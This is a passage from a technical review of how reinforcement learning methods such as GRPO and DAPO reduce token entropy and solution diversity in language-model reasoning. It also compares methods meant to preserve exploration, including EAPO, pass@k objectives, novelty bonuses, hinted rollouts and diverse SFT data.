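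The rises and falls don't cancel, even though GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, because greater confidence makes the effect larger, and Qwen3-4B-Base was consistently more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. The theorem has limited predictive power because the threshold depends on how the network redistributes probability, which researchers have to measure. In Qwen3-4B-Base, average confidence was above the threshold under all three training methods Li and colleagues tried.

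### Does a model trade entropy for reward?

Cui and colleagues also found a simple relation between entropy and accuracy. They trained 11 base models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. None of these runs used a KL penalty or a bonus for entropy. In each one, the results closely fitted

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy on test problems, $H$ is the average entropy per token, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the run. The quantity $e^H$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would have entropy $H$. Accuracy therefore rises in a straight line as the effective number of choices per token falls towards one.

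Entropy can't fall below zero, so the relation implies that performance can't exceed $b - a$. A model with entropy $H$ can gain at most another $a(e^H - 1)$. If its entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1, it has already made 84% of the gain that was possible at 0.5. In these experiments, on average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came within the first 200 of 2,400 updates, so most of the later updates achieved little.

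The researchers also used the relation to predict accuracy from only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models. Their predictions for 200 steps later had a typical error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding. Within that family, the constants $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with model size. Three different reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the constants depend mainly on the model and the data.

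A close fit between entropy and performance doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gains. In an ordinary run, both change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither caused the other. Chen and colleagues point to conflicting findings on whether entropy directly affects performance in their work on random rewards.

Changing entropy independently is a better test, and the results so far don't support a fixed relationship between entropy and accuracy. When Cui and colleagues added an entropy bonus large enough to keep entropy stable, accuracy was no better than in their other runs. A KL penalty also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy. With their own methods for controlling entropy, they saw no relationship between the entropy level they chose and the model's performance.

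Entropy can change even when there is nothing to learn. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses GRPO-style clipping with random rewards and proves that, under certain conditions, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Some of the fall in entropy during an ordinary run may therefore be a side effect of clipping that doesn't improve accuracy.

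Li and colleagues likewise conclude that entropy isn't directly tied to performance. Entropy can hold steady while accuracy improves, depending on which rollouts the update includes. The ceiling is best understood as a forecast for runs without entropy control. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that even then it may not be universal, because studies with other models or with data from outside the current policy have found different patterns. It also fits poorly with Khatri and colleagues' experiments, in which details of the training recipe changed the ceiling.

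Cui and colleagues think their result conditionally supports the view that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base model's limits. But they attribute this ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

### The tokens where reasoning branches

Average entropy hides large differences between tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while answering AIME problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, which means the next token was almost certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is slightly below the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (0.693).

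The uncertain tokens, which Wang and colleagues call forking tokens, were often words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "however", "suppose" and "because". The most predictable tokens were word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. To test how much the forking tokens matter, the researchers varied the sampling temperature separately for forking tokens and for all others. Lowering the temperature for forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it for forking tokens worked much better than raising it for the others, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense.

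The forks, the positions where the model is most uncertain, mostly stayed the same during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, and compared it with the base model on the same text. Of the positions where the trained model was most uncertain, 87% were also among the base model's most uncertain 20%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Entropy changed most at these positions and tended to rise, so this run did not show the collapse that Cui and colleagues describe. DAPO's higher limit may be the reason, since it lets rare tokens gain more probability.

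In another experiment, Wang and colleagues updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training the 8-billion-parameter model only on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. The update rule explains part of this. When the model samples a token that it gave a probability of 99%, that token's logit changes by only 0.01 times the advantage, compared with 0.5 times for a token it gave 50%. Leaving out near-certain tokens therefore removes little of the training signal.

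That doesn't explain why the larger models improved. Wang and colleagues credit better exploration, because overall entropy stayed higher when they trained on the top 20%. But the 32-billion-parameter model's answers also became about 24% longer, so some of its gain may come from reasoning longer on each problem. The benefit at 8 billion parameters is too small to support much of a conclusion.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also links uncertain tokens to exploration. It found higher entropy at connecting words, during self-checking and in rarely used solutions. The reward can reduce this entropy. In *Anti-Length Shift* (2026), a model trained to give shorter answers soon became almost deterministic at its branching words, even with DAPO's higher clipping limit. A word such as "wait" usually leads to more text, so a model can shorten its answers by no longer considering alternatives.

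### Rising and falling entropy in agents

Agents, which call tools or choose actions over many turns, can show a different pattern. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained models on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Entropy fell at first, then repeatedly rose sharply and fell again. Accuracy often stalled or dropped while entropy was rising.

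Exploration first falls as the model learns the rules of the interface. An action counts only if it follows the required format, and pre-training teaches a model little about such formats. Early in training, the model shifts probability from many kinds of malformed action to a much smaller set of valid ones, so the share of valid actions rises quickly.

By then, the model's successful and failed attempts look very similar in its internal representations. An update that makes a failed attempt less likely can therefore do the same to a successful one. Let $\ell_i$ be the log-probability of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, let $A_j$ be the advantage of attempt $j$, and let $c_j$ measure how closely attempt $j$'s gradient aligns with the group's gradients on average. After a small update, the group's average log-probability changes in proportion to

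$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Delta\ell_i \;\propto\; \sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j\,c_j.$$

The sum is negative when failed attempts have strongly aligned gradients. For example, if reinforcing a successful attempt raises its log-probability by 1, but penalising a similar failure lowers the successful attempt's log-probability by 1.2, the net change is -0.2. The successful attempt becomes 18% less probable despite its reward. As valid attempts lose probability, everything else the model could write becomes more probable, and entropy rises.

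The added variety is mostly unhelpful. When entropy rose, models repeated sentences more often and chose product attributes that did not appear on the shopping page. But varied attempts also have less similar representations, so penalising a failed attempt lowers the probability of successful ones less. Successful attempts then become more likely again, and entropy falls until the model's attempts are similar enough for it to rise again.

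The researchers support this account with direct measurements. On WebShop, failed attempts interfered with the rest of the group much more strongly before a sharp rise in entropy than after it. The average log-probability of correct attempts also fell during training, as it should if the explanation is right. Training that pushed the representations of successes and failures apart made the runs more stable, and this intervention is better evidence than the correlations alone.

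Agents don't always follow this cycle. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on runs with one or a few GPUs, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. It also lists a collapse followed by an explosion as a common way for runs to fail. Whether entropy recovers probably depends on the task and training settings as well as the number of turns.

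### What entropy leaves out

Average token entropy is a poor measure of how many methods a model uses. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains one 50/50 choice between factoring and completing the square. That choice has an entropy of 0.693 and adds only 0.0007 to the average, so the model could lose one of the methods without visibly changing the average. If the answer also contains 100 50/50 choices between words such as "so" and "thus", those add 0.07, although they don't affect which method the model uses.

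Averaging entropy over an answer also hides how it changes from token to token. Two answers can have the same average even if entropy rose briefly in one and steadily in the other. *EDIS* (2026) tracks these changes and finds patterns that help distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning.

A fall in entropy can also be a good sign. In the three-method example, if the model stopped guessing but kept its original two-to-one preference for factoring, its entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.64 and it would lose only wrong answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for low entropy without checking its answers. The reported improvement makes sense if the model's preferred answers were already correct more often than the alternatives.

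A model can also become more confident than its accuracy justifies. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. Checking calibration on new problems can therefore help show whether a fall in entropy was justified, but not whether the model has lost a method. A model that always factors and is always right is perfectly calibrated, even if it can no longer solve the problem another way.

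## Which methods keep a model exploring, and how well do they work?

Researchers have tried to protect rare solutions by changing the update, the objective, the reward, the prompts that attempts start from, and the examples a model sees before reinforcement learning begins. Most of these methods beat plain GRPO in the papers that propose them, though some raise pass@k but leave pass@1 unchanged or slightly lower. The methods are hard to compare because, as Yang and colleagues point out, papers typically change one component of a training recipe without relating it to the others.

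### Changing the update

DAPO raises GRPO's upper clipping limit. Under the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a 50% probability can gain 10 percentage points in one batch, but a token with a 1% probability can gain only 0.2. If the upper limit rises to 0.28 and every batch pushes a rare token as far as the limit allows, the token needs 16 batches to climb from 1% to 50%, instead of 22. DAPO leaves the lower limit unchanged, so rare tokens don't become easier to eliminate.

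The evidence for this change is mixed. Entropy held up in Wang, Yu and colleagues' run with DAPO but collapsed at branching words in *Anti-Length Shift*. In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) compared GRPO and DAPO on three Qwen models, training a short learned prefix instead of the models' weights. On four mathematics benchmarks, DAPO had the higher pass@4 in six of the twelve comparisons. DAPO also changes other parts of GRPO, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the limit.

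A more direct approach adds the policy's entropy to the objective, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. The bonus then changes the logit of choice $a$ in proportion to

$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\alpha\,p_a\,(\log p_a + H).$$

In the first quadratic example (probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3), this comes to −0.17α for factoring, +0.12α for completing the square and +0.05α for guessing. The bonus helps preserve the rarer correct method, but it also makes guessing, the wrong method, more likely. This may be why Cui and colleagues could keep entropy steady with such a bonus but did not improve accuracy.

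Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, use entropy differently for right and wrong answers. They first took correct and incorrect answers from Qwen3-4B-Base, cut each one off at a point where the model was either uncertain or confident, and had the model finish it 64 times. When the original answer was correct, the model succeeded again 39% of the time from uncertain points and 58% from confident ones. When the original was incorrect, the model reached a correct answer 16% of the time from uncertain points and 7% from confident ones. So success after an uncertain choice is fragile and worth reinforcing, and the model is more likely to recover from a failure if the choice before it was uncertain.

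Their method, EAPO, spreads a rollout's advantage $A$ unevenly over its tokens. It rescales each token's entropy to a number $h_t$ between 0 and 1, using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the batch, and gives the token the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\kappa\,\text{sign}(A)\,h_t)}{\text{mean}_u \exp(\kappa\,\text{sign}(A)\,h_u)},$$

where $\kappa$ sets how uneven the weights are. Take an answer of four tokens, one of them very uncertain ($h = 1$) and three certain ($h = 0$), with $\kappa = 1$. If the answer is right, the uncertain token gets 1.90 times the usual credit and the others 0.70 times. If it is wrong, the uncertain token gets only 0.44 times the usual penalty and the others 1.19 times. The total for the answer doesn't change.

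Yeo and colleagues compared EAPO with GRPO and four other methods on six mathematics benchmarks. Each cell below gives the average accuracy of a single attempt, then the average pass@32.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 / 48.9 | 23.8 / 54.7 | 69.3 / 86.5 | 71.5 / 88.2 |
| GRPO | 24.5 / 50.4 | 26.8 / 52.2 | 70.4 / 86.6 | 73.3 / 88.8 |
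| GRPO with an entropy bonus on each token | 25.4 / 53.4 | 27.3 / 52.9 | 71.3 / 87.7 | 73.1 / 89.3 |
| Updating only the most uncertain 20% of tokens | 24.5 / 51.1 | 29.7 / 54.5 | 70.2 / 86.6 | 73.7 / 89.8 |
| EAPO | 31.0 / 61.3 | 34.0 / 65.6 | 72.4 / 88.9 | 74.3 / 91.4 |

EAPO raised both measures on all four models. Its single-attempt accuracy was about seven points higher than GRPO's on the two base models, but only one or two points higher on the models that could already reason at length, which are closer to what developers deploy. Four of the six benchmarks have only about 30 problems each, so a single problem changes pass@32 there by about three points.

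### Changing the objective

GRPO scores every attempt separately, so a developer who cares about pass@k is optimising the wrong quantity. One remedy is to reward a set of attempts together. In the simplest version, the model makes $k$ attempts, and they all earn a reward of 1 if at least one is correct. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) and other groups have proposed objectives of this kind.

For a problem with success rate $p$, the gradient of this objective is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k = 8$, the factor is 7.5 when the success rate is 1% and 0.06 when it is 50%. On average, training for pass@k therefore gives hard problems more weight and nearly eliminates updates on easy ones. It doesn't make the model prefer a rare correct method to a common one. In the quadratic example, factoring would still gain 2.5 times as much as completing the square at the first step,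 but the narrowing would be about 570 times slower because the model already solves the problem 70% of the time. A problem the model never solves still gives no signal. Yuan, Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Yu (2025) that pass@k works better as a diagnostic of exploration than as a training objective.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues' own method, Bayesian boundary gating, follows from their overtraining analysis. It acts on whole problems, in four steps:

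1. Draw $n = 8$ rollouts for a problem and count the successes, $m$.
2. Treat every success rate as equally likely beforehand, and work out which rates are plausible given $m$.
3. Average $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ over those rates. The result, $u$, estimates how much pass@k would improve if the model got slightly better at this problem.
4. Multiply the problem's update by $u$, or skip the update if $u$ falls below 0.09.

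For a problem with no successes, the average simplifies to $u = k(n+1)/(n+k)$. With the researchers' setting of $k = 16$, this weight is 6.0. It falls to 2.1 after one success, 0.66 after two and 0.19 after three, and problems with four or more successes drop out. Groups with no successes still count because each wrong answer earns −1, as in the researchers' experiment on unsolved problems.

The researchers added gating to W-RF, an existing version of REINFORCE that shrinks the reward for correct answers so that penalties for wrong ones have more influence on training. The matched baseline is therefore W-RF without gating. The table gives pass@1, then pass@256, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

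| Benchmark | Base model | W-RF | W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | W-RF with gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Gating brought pass@256 back to the base model's level but lowered pass@1 by one or two points on three of the benchmarks. Pass@256 rose clearly above the base model's only on the AIME, where the gain was three problems out of 30. Stopping W-RF after a quarter of the training recovered much of the loss on OlympiadBench and about half of it on MinervaMath. The paper gives two sets of figures for the full W-RF run that differ by up to about a point, so differences of that size mean little.

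Gating saves less computation than it might seem to, because the model has to generate eight rollouts before anyone can tell that a problem is too easy, and it may go through many such problems to fill a batch.

### Rewarding rare answers

Classical reinforcement learning often encourages exploration by adding a reward bonus for actions the learner has rarely tried. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) bases its counts on final answers. Counting whole responses would be useless, because a language model almost never writes the same text twice. Even after a large number of samples, the paper's base models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average.

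Narrowing also spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones. During GRPO training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B produced fewer distinct answers to their unsolved problems than the base model did in the same number of samples. GRPO gets no signal from unsolved problems, so the loss of variety came from the models becoming more certain on the problems they had solved.

If the model has given answer $a$ to problem $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

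$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}.$$

Suppose eight rollouts for one problem all give wrong answers. Five say 12, two say 15 and one says 20.

| Final answer | Rollouts in this group | Times seen before | Bonus | Bonus minus the mean of the other rollouts | Bonus minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 100 | 0.10 | −0.17 | −0.40 |
| 15 | 2 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
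| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.86 | +0.50 |

Plain GRPO would learn nothing from this group. Adding the bonus, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the advantage moves the model towards reasoning that leads to new results.

The plain bonus in the fourth column helped both models solve more of their training problems, but it clearly improved test results only for Llama on the easier dataset. Song and colleagues suspect that it sends the model back to wrong answers too often. Theorists designed such bonuses for problems where a learner has to repeat an action to find out how good it is, but a mathematics answer is either right or wrong, so one try is enough. The methods in the last two columns subtract a baseline, which turns the bonus into a penalty for answers the model keeps repeating.

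Averaged over three training runs, the version that subtracts a constant did better than GRPO on every test measure from pass@1 to pass@32 except Qwen's pass@1 early in training. This version needs two safeguards. The researchers set the bonus to zero when every rollout in a group is right, because otherwise it would punish the model for repeating the correct answer. They also leave the tokens of the final answer out of the update, so that the model can't collect the bonus by reasoning as before and writing down a different number.

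This kind of bonus can't preserve different methods of reaching the same answer. Factoring and completing the square both give the roots of the quadratic, so they share one count. The bonus helps a model find a first success much more than it helps the model keep a second method. It would also do little for questions with only two possible answers.

### Rewarding unusual reasoning

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compare the reasoning itself. They average the model's last-layer activations over all the tokens of a rollout to get one vector $h_i$, compress it, and combine the $G$ vectors in a group into a matrix. The bonus is

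$$b_i = h_i^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{G} h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The bonus lies between 0 and 1 and is large when a rollout points in a direction that the others don't. If three of four rollouts have the vector (1, 0) and the fourth has (0, 1), then for a very small $\lambda$ the three get about 0.33 each and the fourth gets about 1. Similar rollouts in effect share one bonus between them. The developer multiplies $b_i$ by a weight and adds it to the reward. The idea is close to SpannerSampling, the theoretical algorithm described earlier that scores only answers with sufficiently different features.

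The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this bonus, with plain GRPO, and with a rival method that gives more reward for correct answers to which the model assigned low probability. On GSM8K, MATH and the 2024 AIME, the GRPO model's pass@k fell below the original model's at large $k$. The representation bonus preserved or improved the original model's pass@k, with small losses at low $k$. On the AIME, 80 attempts from the model trained with the bonus matched 256 from the GRPO model. The rival method did slightly better than the bonus on the AIME up to 64 attempts and worse beyond that.

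How well a novelty bonus works depends on how it measures novelty. Tuyls and colleagues tested their measure without any training, by using it to choose a varied subset from a large pool of finished answers. This selection helped strong models find a correct answer in fewer checks, but it did nothing for some weak models and made others worse. It also stopped helping when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, probably because incoherent answers also count as novel. In training, the reward for correctness partly offsets this problem, but a wrong, unusual rollout still earns the bonus.

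### Changing where attempts start

A hint can make a rare method common without any change to the reward. If naming a method in the prompt raises its share of rollouts from 1% to 50%, the model needs an average of two rollouts to use it, instead of 100.

*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces NudgeRL, a training method based on this idea. A small outside model, GPT-4o mini, suggests two strategies for each problem, such as "Pythagorean theorem", without solving it. Half the time, a rollout gets one of these strategies as a hint, chosen at random. Otherwise it gets no hint.

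The first is that one hint may be much better than the other. NudgeRL splits the advantage of a rollout with reward $r$ into a comparison with other rollouts that had the same hint and a comparison between hints:

$$A = (r - \bar r_{\text{hint}}) + \lambda\,(\bar r_{\text{hint}} - \bar r).$$

Suppose three of four rollouts succeed with hint A and one of four with hint B. Ordinary GRPO ($\lambda = 1$) gives every success the same advantage of 0.5 before rescaling. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a success with hint A gets 0.375 and a success with hint B gets 0.625, so the model learns more from each success with the less reliable strategy.

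Users also won't supply hints, so a second term in the loss trains the model to give the same answers when the prompt has no hint, weighting each answer by its advantage.

The table compares Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 trained with NudgeRL and with GRPO at different numbers of rollouts per problem. Accuracy is pass@1 averaged over five mathematics tests, and compute is in units of $10^{18}$ operations.

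| Method | Rollouts per problem | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 40.2% | – | – |
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4% | 10.8 | 0.34 |
| GRPO | 16 | 47.0% | 22.0 | 0.70 |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7% | 44.7 | 1.42 |
| GRPO | 64 | 45.1% | 87.6 | 2.79 |
| NudgeRL | 8 | 48.9% | 9.0 | 0.49 |

With the same number of rollouts, NudgeRL scored 3.5 points higher than GRPO but used 44% more compute. It also beat 16-rollout GRPO while using less compute, and its pass@k was higher than eight-rollout GRPO's at every $k$ tested. NudgeRL is one of the few exploration methods whose main result is about pass@1. But GRPO's accuracy dropped by 3.6 points when the rollouts doubled from 32 to 64. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to instability, and a drop that large makes it hard to be sure of NudgeRL's 3.5-point gain.

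It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from exploration. Hints chosen at random from the pool worked better than those ranked best, which suggests that variety matters more than good advice. However, hints the model wrote for itself worked less well, so some of the gain may come from knowledge from GPT-4o mini.

Xu and colleagues replace written hints with learned ones. They freeze the model and train two soft prefixes, which are sequences of vectors placed before the prompt in place of tokens. One starts as a written instruction to set up equations and solve them exactly, and the other as an instruction to split the problem into cases. The training uses the usual reward for correct answers, plus a small reward when a classifier can identify from an answer which prefix produced it. Without that second reward, both prefixes could end up producing the same kind of answer.

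The table shows results on MATH-500, with pass@4 followed by the average accuracy of the four attempts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 / 32.9 | 52.0 / 30.0 | 58.6 / 33.7 |
| GRPO on the prefixes only | 49.4 / 34.8 | 57.6 / 43.5 | 66.4 / 40.2 |
| The same, with the reward for distinct prefixes | 60.0 / 42.3 | 69.2 / 50.5 | 67.2 / 41.0 |
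| GRPO on the whole model | 60.2 / 47.6 | 69.2 / 59.8 | 74.2 / 65.3 |

The reward for distinct prefixes added 11.6 points of pass@4 on the 4-billion-parameter model but only 0.8 on the largest. Ordinary GRPO on the whole model matched or beat the prefixes everywhere except on the 4-billion-parameter model with more than four attempts, and it led by 24 points in average accuracy at 8 billion parameters. The prefixes look like a weak replacement for training the model, although training them takes three to six times less compute.

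### Varying the examples before reinforcement learning

Developers can also widen the range of a model's attempts before reinforcement learning starts, by choosing varied SFT data. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) compares two copies of a model, one trained on varied solutions and the other on similar ones, after both go through the same reinforcement learning. Both datasets come from a large pool of correct solutions. Fixed rules label the steps in each solution and convert their frequency, order and transitions into a list of numbers. For the varied dataset, the researchers cluster the solutions by these numbers and, within each cluster, keep adding the solution farthest from those already chosen. For the similar dataset, they take the same number of solutions from one region where solutions are packed closely together.

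They tested OLMo3-7B on RLVE, a collection of puzzle generators with automatic checkers. With eight attempts per puzzle, the model that had seen varied examples solved 1,133 puzzles that the other model did not, and failed on 53 that the other model solved. The researchers report that it solved 95.67% of the puzzles the other model solved, which implies totals of about 2,300 and 1,220. It also did better on puzzles harder than any in either stage of training, and it led by 16.9 percentage points on types of puzzle absent from the SFT data.

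These are single runs, and they compare two extremes, since nobody would deliberately pick the most uniform solutions. The researchers tested the practical benefit more fairly on three public collections of reasoning data, comparing their selection with random choice and four other selection rules. Their selection gave higher average scores after reinforcement learning in every comparison, with relative gains between 1.2% and 10.8%. A 1.2% gain would raise a score of 50 to 50.6. However, the selection takes little computation, about three hours on ordinary processors for 2.1 million solutions.

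Varied solutions often come from several teachers, and some teachers are better than others. Qwen3-4B-Base later reached a pass@1 of 65.1% on MATH-500 after learning from twelve teachers, compared with 34.1% after learning from one teacher with the same number of examples. That difference could reflect the quality of the teachers as much as their variety, so the researchers repeated the selection with solutions that all came from one model. Varied examples still gave an advantage of 3.4 to 6.2 points of pass@8 over ten mathematics benchmarks.

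Zhang and colleagues think the varied examples help because they leave more problems that the model solves only some of the time, which are the only problems GRPO can learn from. In a sample of 64 mathematics prompts, OLMo3-7B had mixed results before reinforcement learning on 35 (54.7%) after varied examples and on 30 (46.9%) after similar ones. The explanation is plausible, and a similar pattern appeared on RLVE, but a difference of five prompts is weak evidence.

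### Replication, scale and reach

DAPO's higher clipping limit is the most widely used of these methods. Several groups cited in this report trained with it, including Wang, Yu and colleagues on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues' loss also has separate upper and lower limits. But none of these experiments changed the limit alone, so its wide use as a default setting doesn't show that its benefit has been replicated.

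For other methods, the closest thing to independent replication is their use as baselines in other researchers' experiments. In Yeo and colleagues' table, Wang, Yu and colleagues' method of updating only the most uncertain 20% of tokens raised accuracy over GRPO by three points on Qwen3-8B-Base and made almost no difference on the other three models. The original experiments had found the largest gains in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, sizes that Yeo and colleagues did not test. In the same table, the entropy bonus raised accuracy by a point or less on three models and lowered it slightly on the fourth. Baseline results may understate a method's benefit, because researchers have less reason to tune a rival's settings than their own. Even so, these results suggest that published gains are often smaller when other researchers test the method.

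The evidence here for novelty bonuses, boundary gating, hints and learned prefixes comes from the groups that proposed them, on mathematics and a little code, with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Some of the runs were also very short. Lee and colleagues' NudgeRL run used 9 million tokens in total, while Cheng and colleagues' 200-step run would have used more than 170 times as many even if each of its rollouts had only 1,000 tokens. Short comparisons can make the worse option look better, as Khatri and colleagues' results on answer length showed.

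No result so far shows that any of these methods finds solutions the base model could not find. Boundary gating matched the base model's pass@256 almost exactly on the two larger and harder benchmarks, so it avoided losses there but added little. EAPO's lead over the base models is much bigger, but Yeo and colleagues measured it at 32 attempts, where a solution that the base model finds once in 100 tries would usually not appear. Tuyls and colleagues report that their model's answers were less probable under the original model than GRPO's were. This shows that the answers were unusual, but they included wrong answers as well as right ones. Zhang and colleagues' varied examples came from other models, so the new solutions may have come from those models.

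Lee and colleagues report a case more typical of what these methods achieve. On one problem from the 2025 AIME, the decisive step was the shoelace formula, which gives the area of a polygon from the coordinates of its corners. The GRPO model used it only once in the researchers' samples, while the NudgeRL model used it regularly. The model was already capable of using the formula, but ordinary training had left it too rare to help much.
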